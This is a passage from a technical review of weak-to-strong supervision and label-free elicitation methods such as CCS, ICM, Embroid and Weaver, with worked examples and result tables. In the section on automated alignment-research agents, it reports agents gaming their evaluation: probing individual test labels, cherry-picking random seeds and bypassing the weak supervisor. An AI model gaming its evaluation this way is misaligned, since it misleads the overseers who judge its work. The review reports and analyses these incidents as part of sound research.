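| Labels chosen by a public reward model | 78.4% | 62% | 0.93 |
| Labels chosen by the trust function | 80.9% | 96% | 0.99 |
| True labels | 81.2% | 100% | 1 |

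Recovery rose from 12% to 96%, while PGR rose only from 0.83 to 0.99. The untrained student already had a PGR of 0.81, because it was far better than its supervisor at answering the questions. A high PGR can therefore be poor evidence of what the weak labels contributed, and any study that reports one should also report the student's performance without them. Recovery can make small differences look large, since the whole range from no training to training on true labels is only 7.4 points here.

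This student is also the most extreme case. For five students from another model family, random weak labels already recovered 71% to 87%, and the trust function raised the range to 93% to 104%. On competition mathematics, the trust function recovered 89% to 92%, compared with 73% to 85% for unselected labels.

Recovery can exceed 100% because the "true labels" student trains on ordinary examples, and some examples are more useful for training than others. On chess puzzles, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 39.9% with true labels, 38.1% with random weak labels and 44.1% with weak labels chosen by the trust function. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the chosen puzzles but replaced the weak supervisor's moves with the correct ones, the student scored 43.6%. Choosing good puzzles therefore accounted for most of the advantage over true labels. A few of the moves marked as wrong were also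 strong moves, according to a chess engine.

The trust function still needs true labels, because it learns from questions with known answers. It worked on new questions in the same format as the training questions but became less reliable when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. On questions that nobody can answer, its success would depend on whether errors show up in the supervisor's activations in the same way as on questions that people can check.

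### A label model found by AI agents

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to search for better methods. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. A student model with 4 billion parameters learned from a supervisor with 0.5 billion to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer. This task resembles the reward modelling on which weak labels had done so badly.

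Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Their baselines, including a carefully optimised prompt for the untrained student, mostly scored around 0.2, so this student did not start with most of the gap already closed. In five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents reached 0.97. Five of the methods they found were:

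| Method | What it does with the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | Gives more weight to labels that agree with contrast-consistent search (the subject of a later section), then adjusts the student to give consistent answers | 0.93 |
| EM Posterior | Corrects each label using an estimate of when the supervisor errs | 0.78 |
| Overlap Density | Keeps the half that fits best with the student's representation of the examples | 0.75 |
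| MDL Curriculum | Trains on the supervisor's more confident half first, then on everything | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Softens labels that the student has trouble learning | 0.62 |

Every method except the curriculum uses the strong model to assess the weak labels. EM Posterior is effectively a label model that combines votes from the weak supervisor and the strong model before fine-tuning.

The method first asks the strong model which of two responses is better, using several wordings and presenting the responses in both orders. Each answer gives a margin, the log-probability of choosing response A minus that of choosing B. The method combines these margins into a prior probability that A is better. Their spread shows how stable the strong model's preference is.

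Next, it estimates the supervisor's error rates. Dawid and Skene gave each doctor a single table of error rates, but EM Posterior lets the rates vary between examples, depending on how confident the supervisor is, how large and stable the strong model's margins are, and whether the two models agree. For each example, the method estimates the chance that the supervisor picks A when A is better and the chance that it picks A when B is better. The method chooses the formulas for these chances that make the observed weak labels most probable.

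Bayes' rule then combines the two sources. Suppose the strong model gives A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B. On examples like this one, the supervisor picks B 40% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better. The odds of A to B are (0.7 × 0.4) to (0.3 × 0.7), or 0.28 to 0.21, so A has a 57% chance of being better and the label changes to A. If the supervisor were right 90% of the time on such examples, the odds would be 0.07 to 0.27, so B would have a 79% chance and the label would stay B.

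Finally, the method trains the student on these probabilities, re-estimates the supervisor's error rates from the student's predictions, and recomputes the labels. It does this twice, alternating between labels and parameters as in expectation maximization. The finished student classifies new examples by itself.

With only two sources, agreement alone isn't enough to determine how accurate each one is, as the copied labelling function showed. EM Posterior avoids this problem by using the strong model's preferences as its prior instead of estimating their reliability. If the strong model is confidently wrong about some type of response, the prior carries that error into the corrected labels. The two sources also become less independent in later rounds, because the student has by then trained on labels that the supervisor helped produce, so some of their agreement comes from copying.

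### From small models to production

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on other tasks, retuning only the settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that that method relied heavily on the strong model's answers before fine-tuning, which were much poorer for code.

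They then tried a method based on EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system and data about which responses people find helpful. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. (Anthropic describes the method tried there as the agents' most effective, but the technical account identifies it as the EM-based one, which had not scored highest.)

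They attribute this to the strong model's preferences on the production data being too weak to correct the labels. A prior close to 50% leaves nearly every label unchanged. In the earlier calculation, if the strong model gives A a 52% chance instead of 70%, the odds become 0.208 to 0.336, A's probability falls to 38%, and the corrected label agrees with the supervisor.

Wen and colleagues suspect that the model does have these preferences, and that they failed to elicit them because they made it choose between "A" and "B" in a single token, without reasoning first. That is plausible, but it means the method for eliciting the model's knowledge had its own elicitation problem, which someone would have to solve before the method could work.

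### Methods chosen by their scores on true labels

The agents never saw the true labels directly, and the methods in the table don't use any when they run. But an agent could submit predictions any number of times and receive a PGR computed from true labels each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set "essentially" a validation set.

Some agents exploited the scores in ways unrelated to weak supervision. One trained models with many random seeds and used the best-scoring one to train the next generation. Agents also worked out individual test labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On the mathematics task, one agent ignored the supervisor and picked the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

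Honest trial and error also inflates scores, though by less. If 100 variants of a method all have a real PGR of 0.50 and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05, the best of the 100 scores will be about 0.63 on average. Luck of this kind can't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, and the best method's success on mathematics is further evidence that it works. Tuning may still explain a good part of some results. For example, the curriculum scored 0.68, while one of the hand-tuned baselines, which also trained on the supervisor's most confident labels, scored no more than 0.23. The main difference is that the curriculum then trains on the remaining labels at a lower learning rate.

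The study shows that a procedure can recover nearly all of this student's ability from these weak labels, but not that anyone could have found that procedure without true labels. Zhu and colleagues' experiments with validation labels raised the same problem on a smaller scale. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against true labels many times, but they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of that process, so their results on those are a fairer test.

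The natural plan for questions nobody can answer is to choose a method using questions people can check and hope it also works on the rest. Results on code and in production show that this has had mixed success so far. EleutherAI concludes that even when a model generalizes as intended, confirming this requires a more reliable signal than ordinary human supervision.

The agents may also depend on having a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, class the weak-to-strong study among tasks that a program can grade. They gave later agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, with no such score to improve, and asked the papers' authors to review the results. The agents handled the engineering but made little progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both submissions. Two papers are a small sample, and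 the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) shares two authors with the weak-to-strong study but addresses a different problem. In it, agents searched for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark kept out of the search and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is better evidence of transfer than the weak-to-strong study had. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks already measure them. They contrast these failures with eliciting latent knowledge, which they class as hard to supervise.

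## What is gained when the heuristics are prompts to the pretrained model itself?

Asking a pretrained model several narrow questions and merging its answers can be far more accurate than asking it one direct question. The gain has usually been largest with models that answer the direct question badly, and part of it comes from the person who writes the questions rather than from the model.

The EM Posterior method in the previous section combined a strong model's answers to several wordings of a question with labels from a weaker model. Prompted weak supervision needs no separate supervisor, because all the votes come from the pretrained model.

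### Ten questions about a YouTube comment

A prompted labelling function has two parts: a template that inserts the example into a question, and a label map that turns the model's answer into a vote or an abstention. Smith and colleagues made theirs by rewriting WRENCH's hand-written rules as yes/no questions. For spam comments on YouTube they wrote ten, nine of which begin "Does the following comment". "Yes" is a vote for one particular class and "no" is an abstention, since a comment without a web link, for instance, may or may not be spam. For the invented comment "Love this song!! Check out my cover on my channel", a model might answer as follows:

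| Does the following comment... | Answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| reference the speaker's channel or video? | yes | spam |
| ask the reader to do something? | yes | spam |
| contain the words "check out"? | yes | spam |
| ask you to subscribe to a channel? | no | abstains |
| have a URL? | no | abstains |
| talk about a song? | yes | not spam |
| express a very strong sentiment? | yes | not spam |
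| express a subjective opinion? | yes | not spam |
| mention a person's name? | no | abstains |
| (Is it) fewer than 5 words? | no | abstains |

The vote is tied at three all. Suppose the label model has estimated, from how often the prompts agree across many comments, that the three prompts voting "spam" are each 80% accurate and the three voting "not spam" are each 60% accurate. With balanced classes and independent errors, the odds of spam are 4³ to 1.5³, or about 19 to 1, a 95% probability. A student model (here RoBERTa) then trains on these probabilities and classifies new comments without the large model.

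A prompt matches more loosely than the rule it replaces. WRENCH's rule for "check out" was right every time it voted, and it caught 45% of the spam. The prompt about the same two words caught 58%, because the model also answered "yes" to comments with a similar meaning, but only 76% of the prompt's votes were right.

### What the extra questions added

Smith and colleagues got their best results with T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model already trained on many tasks phrased as prompts. The table compares four ways of classifying the test examples. YouTube scores are accuracies, and the others are F1 scores.

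| Task | T0++ asked directly | Student trained on direct answers | Student trained on merged answers | Student trained on hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube spam | 55.6 | 58.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 |
| Text-message spam | 34.0 | 83.2 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| Finding married couples in news | 63.0 | 41.5 | 62.9 | 37.9 |

The source of the gain differs by task. On YouTube, asking "Is the following comment spam?" did little better than giving every comment the same label. Training a student on those answers added 3 points, and replacing the direct question with ten narrow ones added another 33. On text messages, most of the gain came from the student, which scored 49 points higher than the answers it was trained on. On married couples, the full procedure only matched the direct question, though both did far better than the hand-written rules, which rarely vote on this task.

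The YouTube result may be weaker evidence of latent knowledge than it looks, because the direct question was vague. What counts as spam on a video site depends on the site, and the ten questions and their label maps supply a definition. For example, one rule treats a comment of fewer than five words as probably legitimate. This is a fact about the dataset that the rule's author knew and T0++ could not have inferred. A fairer comparison would put the same definition into the direct prompt. Smith and colleagues split the task partly because models of the time had difficulty with long, nuanced instructions. Current models follow such instructions much better, so this reason for splitting a task is now much weaker.

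The method also did worse with the three InstructGPT models from OpenAI that Smith and colleagues tried. For all three, a student trained on merged answers did worse on the married-couples task than one trained on direct answers. These models' answers to different questions also overlapped more than T0++'s did, so each additional question gave the label model less new information.

Results also depended heavily on calibration. A language model may favour "yes" whatever the text, so Smith and colleagues measured this bias by inserting meaningless text such as "N/A" into each prompt, then rescaled the answers to remove it. Calibration raised the student's score from 44.9 to 62.9 for T0++ on married couples, but lowered it from 94.7 to 28.3 for the InstructGPT model Ada on text messages. Without true labels, they could not have told whether calibration had helped or hurt.

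### Asking the same question in several ways

Smith and colleagues wrote prompts about different features of a text, while Arora, Narayan and colleagues (2022), in *Ask Me Anything*, mainly varied how they asked the same question. Suppose the task is to decide whether "John went to the park" follows from a text in which John invites Mark to watch *Jurassic Park* at a theater. One prompt has the model turn the claim into a question, such as "Did John go to the park?", and a second has it answer that question from the text. Varying the worked examples and question styles produces three to six of these two-prompt chains for each task, and a label model combines their answers.

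With this method, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 15 of 20 benchmarks. GPT-3 had only a standard prompt with a few solved examples, so the comparison doesn't show how well GPT-3 would do with the same method.

Much of the improvement came from changing the form of the question. On three tasks that test understanding of short passages, GPT-J averaged 41.7% when the prompt restricted its output to options such as "True or False", and 71.5% when the prompt was an open question. Arora and colleagues found that open questions were about 1,000 times as common as the restrictive format in a sample of the model's pretraining text. GPT-J evidently already had the ability, but the unfamiliar format failed to elicit it.

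Merging the answers added less. On the same three tasks, the separate chains averaged 73.2% and the merged answers 79.0%, with most of the gain on one task. Part of the gain may arise because some chains gave no usable answer, which lowered the average for separate chains. Rewording a question can't supply a fact the model never learned, and on Natural Questions, which tests factual recall, the model stayed below GPT-3's 29.9%. Better prompts raised its score from 13.7% to 19.7%, and merging left it at 19.6%.

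### Why prompts to one model share errors

Averaging across prompts should remove errors that depend on the wording, if different wordings cause different errors. On one of Arora and colleagues' tasks, five prompts with different worked examples were each right about 56.5% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right on about 62% of examples. The actual vote was right on 54.5%, slightly worse than a typical single prompt.

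Arora and colleagues also measured how much the prompts' errors overlapped. Of the examples that at least one of two prompts got wrong, both were wrong on 40% to 42%. If the prompts were each 60% accurate and made independent errors, that share would be 25%. At the same accuracy, the measured overlap would mean that when one prompt is wrong, the other is wrong nearly 60% of the time instead of 40%.

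This is unsurprising, since the same network reads the text each time. Take the comment "Check out the guitar solo, love this song". A model that mistakes it for self-promotion may answer "yes" to all three of the questions that indicate spam. The label model would again calculate a 95% probability of spam, because it treats the three votes as independent. If they amount to one judgement, the odds of spam are only 4 to 1.5³, a probability of 54%. A general tendency to answer "yes", or a gap in the training data, can affect many prompts in the same way.

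*Leveraging Large Language Models for Structure Learning in Prompted Weak Supervision* (2024) notes that many label models still assume conditional independence. Arora and colleagues instead searched the votes for dependencies. They found some on nine tasks, and modelling them raised scores by 2.2 points on average. Their label model beat majority voting by up to 8.7 points, and where it did worse, it lost by at most 1 point. But, as with copied rules, such a search can't detect an error that every prompt shares.

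### Comparing answers on similar texts

A model's answers on similar texts can reveal some of the mistakes that rewording misses. *Embroid* (Guha, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts with one prompt's answers for a whole dataset. It then uses separate embedding models, such as BERT, to turn each text into a vector and find the texts with the nearest vectors. If the model answers "positive" more often for these neighbours than for the dataset as a whole, the text gets a vote for "positive", and if less often, a vote for "negative". Each embedding model provides one such vote, and the triplet method merges these votes with the original answer.

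If the prompted model is right on 80% of reviews and a neighbouring review has the same true label 90% of the time, the model's answer for the neighbour is right for the original review at least 72% of the time. Ten such answers can be more reliable than the original one, as long as they aren't all wrong for the same reason. A model that misses sarcasm, for instance, may mislabel a sarcastic review and most of its neighbours. Lang and colleagues' theory of pseudolabel correction likewise requires mislabelled examples to have correctly labelled neighbours.

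Guha and colleagues tested the method on sentence classification with two equally common classes, using 12 tasks for GPT-3.5 and 95 for the open models. Average F1 scores for three of the models were:

| Model | Majority of three prompts | *Ask Me Anything*'s merging of three prompts | Embroid, one prompt | Embroid, three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 6.7 billion parameters | 46.1 | 56.3 | 59.8 | 64.2 |
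| GPT-JT, 6 billion parameters | 69.3 | 74.6 | 75.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.4 | 84.7 | 83.9 | 86.0 |

Across 12 tasks, Embroid with a single prompt raised GPT-3.5's score by an average of 4.9 points and J1-Jumbo's by 10.6. J1-Jumbo is similar in size to GPT-3.5 but started far less accurate. Even on tasks where GPT-JT's prompt already scored above 80, Embroid helped in 89% of cases, by 4.1 points on average. Combining Embroid with step-by-step explanations in the prompt's examples worked better than either alone. On ten tasks, GPT-3.5 scored 76.3 with a plain prompt, 80.1 with the explanations, 81.9 with Embroid, and 85.4 with both.

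Some of this gain comes from knowledge in the embedding models, so it is not elicited from the prompted model. Replacing general embeddings with ones trained on legal or scientific text improved results on most tasks in those fields. Embroid's gain over the original prompt also tended to be larger on tasks where texts with similar embeddings more often had the same label.

These experiments used models from 2021 to 2023, which often failed on simple classification questions that newer models answer well. The size of the gains is therefore a poor guide to how much the same methods would add today.

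### Having the model write the rules

Prompting a model about every example takes many queries. Smith and colleagues needed 333,683 to apply 73 prompts to 4,571 training text messages. Alternatively, a model can write labelling functions as code, which people can inspect and rerun with almost no computation. *ScriptoriumWS* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), first presented at a 2023 workshop, used OpenAI's early code model Codex to do this.

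One of Codex's functions labels a YouTube comment as spam if it contains "subscribe", "like", "share", "comment" or "watch", and as legitimate otherwise. The prompt included a third option for uncertain cases, but the function never uses it. Given only a description of the task, Codex wrote functions that labelled 59% of YouTube comments on average and were 65% accurate, while the human rules labelled 17% and were 83% accurate. Including a few labelled comments in the prompt raised the accuracy of Codex's functions to 79%.

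Once merged, the generated functions sometimes beat the human ones. Averaged over five label models, the functions written with labelled examples scored 84.3% on YouTube against 81.4% for the human rules, but on news topics even the best generated set scored 57.6% against 62.8%. Huang and colleagues also used generated functions to label only the examples that the human rules had missed. Even with the best prompt style for each task, the student's average score fell by 2 points on news topics, the worst result, and rose by 5 on married couples, the best. No prompt style was best on every task, so choosing one requires true labels.

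Better code models haven't removed the main limitation: a keyword rule captures little of what a model can infer from reading each text. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared several automatic labelling systems, using about 1.5% of each dataset as labelled examples. On five of nine datasets, Alchemist, an earlier system in which a language model writes the labelling programs, produced worse labels than a small network trained only on those examples. On news topics, with 1,800 labelled examples, Alchemist scored 0.58 on F1 multiplied by coverage, and the network scored 0.81.

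Lam and colleagues' own system reached 0.87 on that task. It combines keyword rules written by GPT-4.1 with small classifiers trained on the labelled examples. It also uses those examples to discard inaccurate functions. Much of its advantage may therefore come from true labels, as in Zhu and colleagues' comparisons.

### Choosing among a model's own answers

Weak supervision can also combine judgements about answers a model has already given. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer each question 100 times, then used 33 models as verifiers to choose one answer. Some verifiers are reward models, and others are chat models prompted to judge whether an answer is correct. Each verifier acts as a labelling function that labels an answer "correct" or "incorrect".

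Their system, Weaver, turns every verifier's scores into yes/no votes and discards any verifier whose vote is nearly always the same. It estimates the accuracies of the rest from how often pairs of them agree, assuming conditional independence. It then selects the answer most likely to be correct. The average covers four benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and GPQA is the hardest of them.

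| Method | Average | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's first answer | 68.4% | 42.9% |
| Most common of 100 answers | 72.2% | 47.4% |
| Highest average score from ten leading reward models | 69.1% | 41.3% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 72.1% |
| First answer from OpenAI's o3-mini | 86.7% | 74.0% |
| A correct answer whenever the 100 include one | 91.9% | 81.0% |

Weighting matters much more here than it did in the WRENCH comparisons. People adjust ordinary labelling functions until they are reasonably accurate, but these verifiers are ready-made models whose accuracy can differ by more than 30 points. Weaver also filters out verifiers that nearly always vote the same way, and without that filter its score on GPQA fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

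Weaver needs true labels for some questions, usually about 1% of them (five to ten per benchmark), to estimate how often answers are correct and to set the score cut-off for a "yes". Each known answer can label all 100 attempts at its question. Using these labels to set the cut-off, instead of fixing it at 0.5, raised the average from 79.0% to at least 84.5%.

Weaver closed 82% of the gap between Llama's first answer and a perfect choice among the 100. This figure isn't the share of Llama's hidden knowledge that Weaver recovered, because most of the questions are multiple-choice, and a model that is guessing will often pick the right option at least once in 100 attempts. The verifiers also have knowledge of their own, and some were trained specifically to assess mathematical reasoning.

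Adding verifiers in order of accuracy raised the score by up to 8.5 points over the best single one, with diminishing returns. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the levelling off partly to biases that verifiers share on hard questions, so using separate models reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. They also trained a 400-million-parameter student on Weaver's merged labels. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy on held-out questions from the same benchmarks while using less than 0.1% of Weaver's computing power for verification.

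### Asking a stronger model instead

Before merging many answers from one model, a practical user would check how well a better model does with a single answer. With smaller models, Weaver raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 57.2% with majority vote to 70.0%, but majority vote with the 70-billion-parameter version scored 71.6%. Weaver with the larger version narrowly beat o3-mini, but used 100 answers per question and dozens of verifiers.

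The same question applies to Smith and colleagues' results. They left out DaVinci, the most expensive InstructGPT model, because of its cost. By their price list, asking DaVinci directly about every text message would have cost $8.24, while putting all 73 questions to the cheaper Curie cost $72.93. Some current systems have dropped merging. *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026) describes one that searches humanitarian reports for the datasets they cite. One model proposes candidates and a frontier language model judges each in context, although people still label the test set.

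This option isn't available when the model is already the strongest one, which is the case that matters most for eliciting latent knowledge. Narrow questions might still help there, but someone has to know what the answers imply. Smith and colleagues could map "asks the reader to do something" to "spam" because they understood spam. The people watching the vault's camera can ask the predictor many narrow questions about a plan, but if they don't understand how the plan works, they can't tell which answers indicate tampering.

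## Can agreement among a model's own answers replace outside labels?

Agreement among a model's own answers can replace outside labels when the model already represents the intended concept prominently and the prompt points to it. On three standard tasks, models trained on the most coherent labels they could produce did about as well as models trained on outside labels. But coherence shows only that the labels follow some pattern the model knows, which could be a consistent misconception.

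### A probe that separates statements from their negations

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), presented in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), looks for truth in a model's internal activations. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the answer to a clear-cut question. To classify film reviews, CCS makes two texts from each review, one ending with the claim that the review is positive and the other that it is negative. CCS then runs the model on both and records its activations at the end of each text.

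The two sets of activations differ partly because the texts end in different words, "positive" or "negative". CCS removes most of this difference by subtracting each set's average activation from every activation in that set. Otherwise, a probe could call every text ending in "positive" true and every text ending in "negative" false. Its answers would be perfectly consistent but would not depend on the reviews' content.

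CCS then trains a linear probe that turns each text's activations into a probability of being true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "positive" text and p⁻ for the "negative" text, the loss for one review is

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term is small when at least one probability is close to 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
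|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Both terms are necessary. A probe that always answers 50% would minimize the first term on its own, and a probe that calls everything false would minimize the second. Training minimizes the average loss over all the reviews and leaves the language model unchanged.

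The first two rows of the table have the same loss but give opposite answers. A probe that is right about every review fits as well as one that is wrong about every review, because the loss requires the two claims to differ without specifying which is true. Label models have a similar sign ambiguity, which is resolved by assuming that the labelling functions beat chance. Burns, Ye and colleagues instead used the true test labels to see which reading of the probe was more accurate, and reported that one. This inflates the scores only slightly (coin flips would get about 52% instead of 50% on 400 test questions), but a user without true labels could end up with every answer reversed.

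They also suggest a solution that needs no labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides of the probe, one of them is false, so their conjunction, the claim that both are true, is also false. Whichever side the conjunction falls on is therefore the "false" side. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) used such conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. This works only if the model represents the truth of conjunctions in the same way as the truth of simple statements.

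### What the probe recovered

Across ten datasets and five models from 2019 to 2021, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on true labels gave 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between them.

Burns, Ye and colleagues' tests on models with poor outputs are more relevant to latent knowledge. In one, they began the prompt with absurd questions and answers, such as a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% when they asked it directly, while CCS scored 83.8%, slightly more than with the normal prompt. Starting with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than the falsehoods. The other models mostly weren't misled. In a separate test on product reviews, they designed the prompt to make the model's outputs uninformative.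 The outputs still gave 71.6% accuracy, but CCS reached 93.7%.

A much simpler method did nearly as well as CCS, with 70.1% accuracy. It takes the difference between the two activations for each question and uses the direction along which these differences vary most as its probe. Truth was therefore often one of the most salient differences left after the effect of the final word was removed.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS depends on this salience because many other features satisfy its loss equally well. For example, a probe could follow any rule that labels each review "positive" or "negative", such as "positive if it names an actor". If it calls the matching claim true and the other false, its loss is zero. CCS finds sentiment only if the probe can pick it up from the activations more easily than it can pick up such rules. The model must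 also be evaluating the claim as it reads, and Burns, Ye and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear when models do this.

### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), which researchers introduced in 2025, looks for coherence among labels instead of activations. It searches for true/false labels for a whole dataset such that the model, after seeing all the other labelled examples in its prompt, would predict each label. The score of a set of labels is

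score = α × Σᵢ ln P(labelᵢ | exampleᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The sum is called mutual predictability, and α sets its weight. The method's developers illustrate the idea with four claims: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests, and the reverse of each. A claim and its reverse can't both be true. Here are four possible labellings, with invented probabilities:

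| Claims labelled "true" | Probability of each label, given the other three | Mutual predictability | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 90% | −0.42 | 0 |
| Lying and hacking are more harmless | 80% | −0.89 | 0 |
| Honesty and hacking are more harmless | 30% | −4.82 | 0 |
| All four | 90% | −0.42 | 2 |

The third labelling scores badly because no single idea of harmlessness fits it. The fourth is easy to predict, since every label is the same, but it contains two contradictions. The second reverses every label in the first and is just as consistent, so CCS could not distinguish the two. ICM can, because its prompt contains the words "harmless" and "true", whose meanings the model learned in pretraining.

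Even 256 true/false claims have about 10⁷⁷ possible labellings, so ICM can't try them all. It starts with random labels on a few examples. At each step, it picks an example and gives it the label to which the model assigns the higher probability, given the current labels. If this contradicts an existing label, ICM compares the consistent ways of resolving the conflict and takes the one with the highest score. It always accepts a change that raises the total score, and accepts one that lowers it by d with probability e^(−d/T). The temperature T falls from 10 towards 0.01 during the search, so a change that lowers the score by 1 has a 90% chance of being accepted at the start and almost none at the end. Accepting such changes early on helps the search escape from poor labellings.

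ICM's developers tested it on base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. For each task, they fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model on the labels that ICM found with the same model:

| Task | Base model asked directly | CCS | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether answers to questions that invite misconceptions are true (TruthfulQA) | 60% | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
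| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 48% | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 50% | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The outside labels are true labels for the first two tasks and crowdsourced human judgments for the third. ICM came within about a point of training on the true labels and beat training on the crowdsourced ones. On a fourth task, guessing from blog posts whether the author was a man or a woman, ICM scored 79.7%, compared with 80.5% for training on true labels, and it beat training on human annotators' guesses. The developers chose that task because language models are much better at it than people are.

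When all the initial labels were wrong, the search's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, because later steps corrected them. A penalty for logical contradictions was essential for comparing responses, because without it the search almost always ended with the same label on every example. The penalty mattered much less on TruthfulQA.

### A Claude assistant trained without human labels

The developers also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They built 5,000 comparisons of two responses, and the pretrained model labelled each by whether one response was more helpful, harmless and honest than the other. These examples were too long to fit together in a prompt, so the developers used a variant of ICM that splits the dataset into parts. For each part, it fine-tunes a model on the labels of the other parts, relabels the part with that model, and settles contradictions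 in favour of the most confident label. It then repeats the whole process.

A reward model trained on the final labels then supplied the rewards for training an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. A second assistant learned from a reward model trained on the same examples with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two assistants did about equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. The developers attribute this difference to human labels being better on tasks with definite answers.

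Another Claude reward model scored both assistants, so this comparison doesn't show whether people preferred their answers or whether their mathematics was correct. The reward models' own accuracy is a more direct test. ICM's reward model averaged 0.79 on a standard benchmark, better than one trained on 512 human labels but worse than one trained on 5,000. The difference was clearest on two difficult sets of chat and mathematics comparisons, where most reward models were close to chance but the one trained on 5,000 human labels scored 0.66, so those labels provided information that coherence did not.

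Work done "without human labels" also depends on people. Somebody had to describe what the labels should mean, and the developers say people are still needed to check whether the model interprets such descriptions as intended.

### Which ingredients are needed?

ICM combines several ideas. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested whether simpler combinations would suffice. None of their baselines searches for mutually predictable labels. For each baseline, they measured how much it closed the performance gap between the base model and the same model given true labels.

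The simplest baseline puts a few examples with random labels in the prompt. These examples only show the model what the task looks like, yet they closed 53% to 93% of the gap to prompting with true labels. When the task was comparing responses, a single example with a random label scored within 1 point of prompts with true labels. Much of the benefit of outside labels on these tasks therefore comes from showing the model the format of the question, as with the open questions that helped GPT-J.

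Random labels worked less well for checking mathematics, where accuracy levelled off at about 61%, compared with 68% for true labels. Bootstrapping raised accuracy. The model first labels some examples without guidance. Eight of these labels, half "true" and half "false", go into the prompt for labelling a second batch, and up to 128 labels from that batch go into the prompt for the test questions. Accuracy on mathematics did not improve much until the second round. Using only the most confident labels helped at first but made little difference after two rounds.

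Consistency also helped. Suppose the model gives a correct solution an 80% chance of being right and a wrong solution to the same problem a 65% chance. Judged separately, both are labelled "true", which is wrong for the second. But the solutions reach different answers, so at most one can be right, and labelling only the more probable one "true" makes both labels correct. For mathematics and for comparing responses, fine-tuning on the base model's direct answers, corrected in this way, worked almost as well as training on true labels. Bootstrapping and consistency together closed 83% to 100% of the gap when used with prompting, and 91% to 99% when used with fine-tuning.

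So these tasks don't show that ICM's elaborate search is necessary, though bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability indirectly, since each new label depends on earlier ones. The search also takes a lot of computation, because checking one label requires running the model on every example labelled so far. Labelling n examples therefore takes at least about n²/2 runs, or 33,000 for 256 examples and 3.3 million for 2,560. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code. In their run on response comparisons, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples, and they would have needed true labels to know to stop at 75%.

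They identify two problems with the original tests. The prompts ended in a stray space, which makes a Llama model more likely to predict a number next and may have lowered the base model's scores. The consistency rule for TruthfulQA also leaked the true labels, because it required answers to the same question to receive the same predicted label whenever they had the same true label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the rule groups London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg because all four are wrong. If the model labels London correctly, the rule gives it the correct label for the other three. Removing the rule lowered TruthfulQA accuracy only moderately, so the leak probably doesn't explain most of ICM's result. But it does make 90.9% an overestimate of what the method could do without labels.

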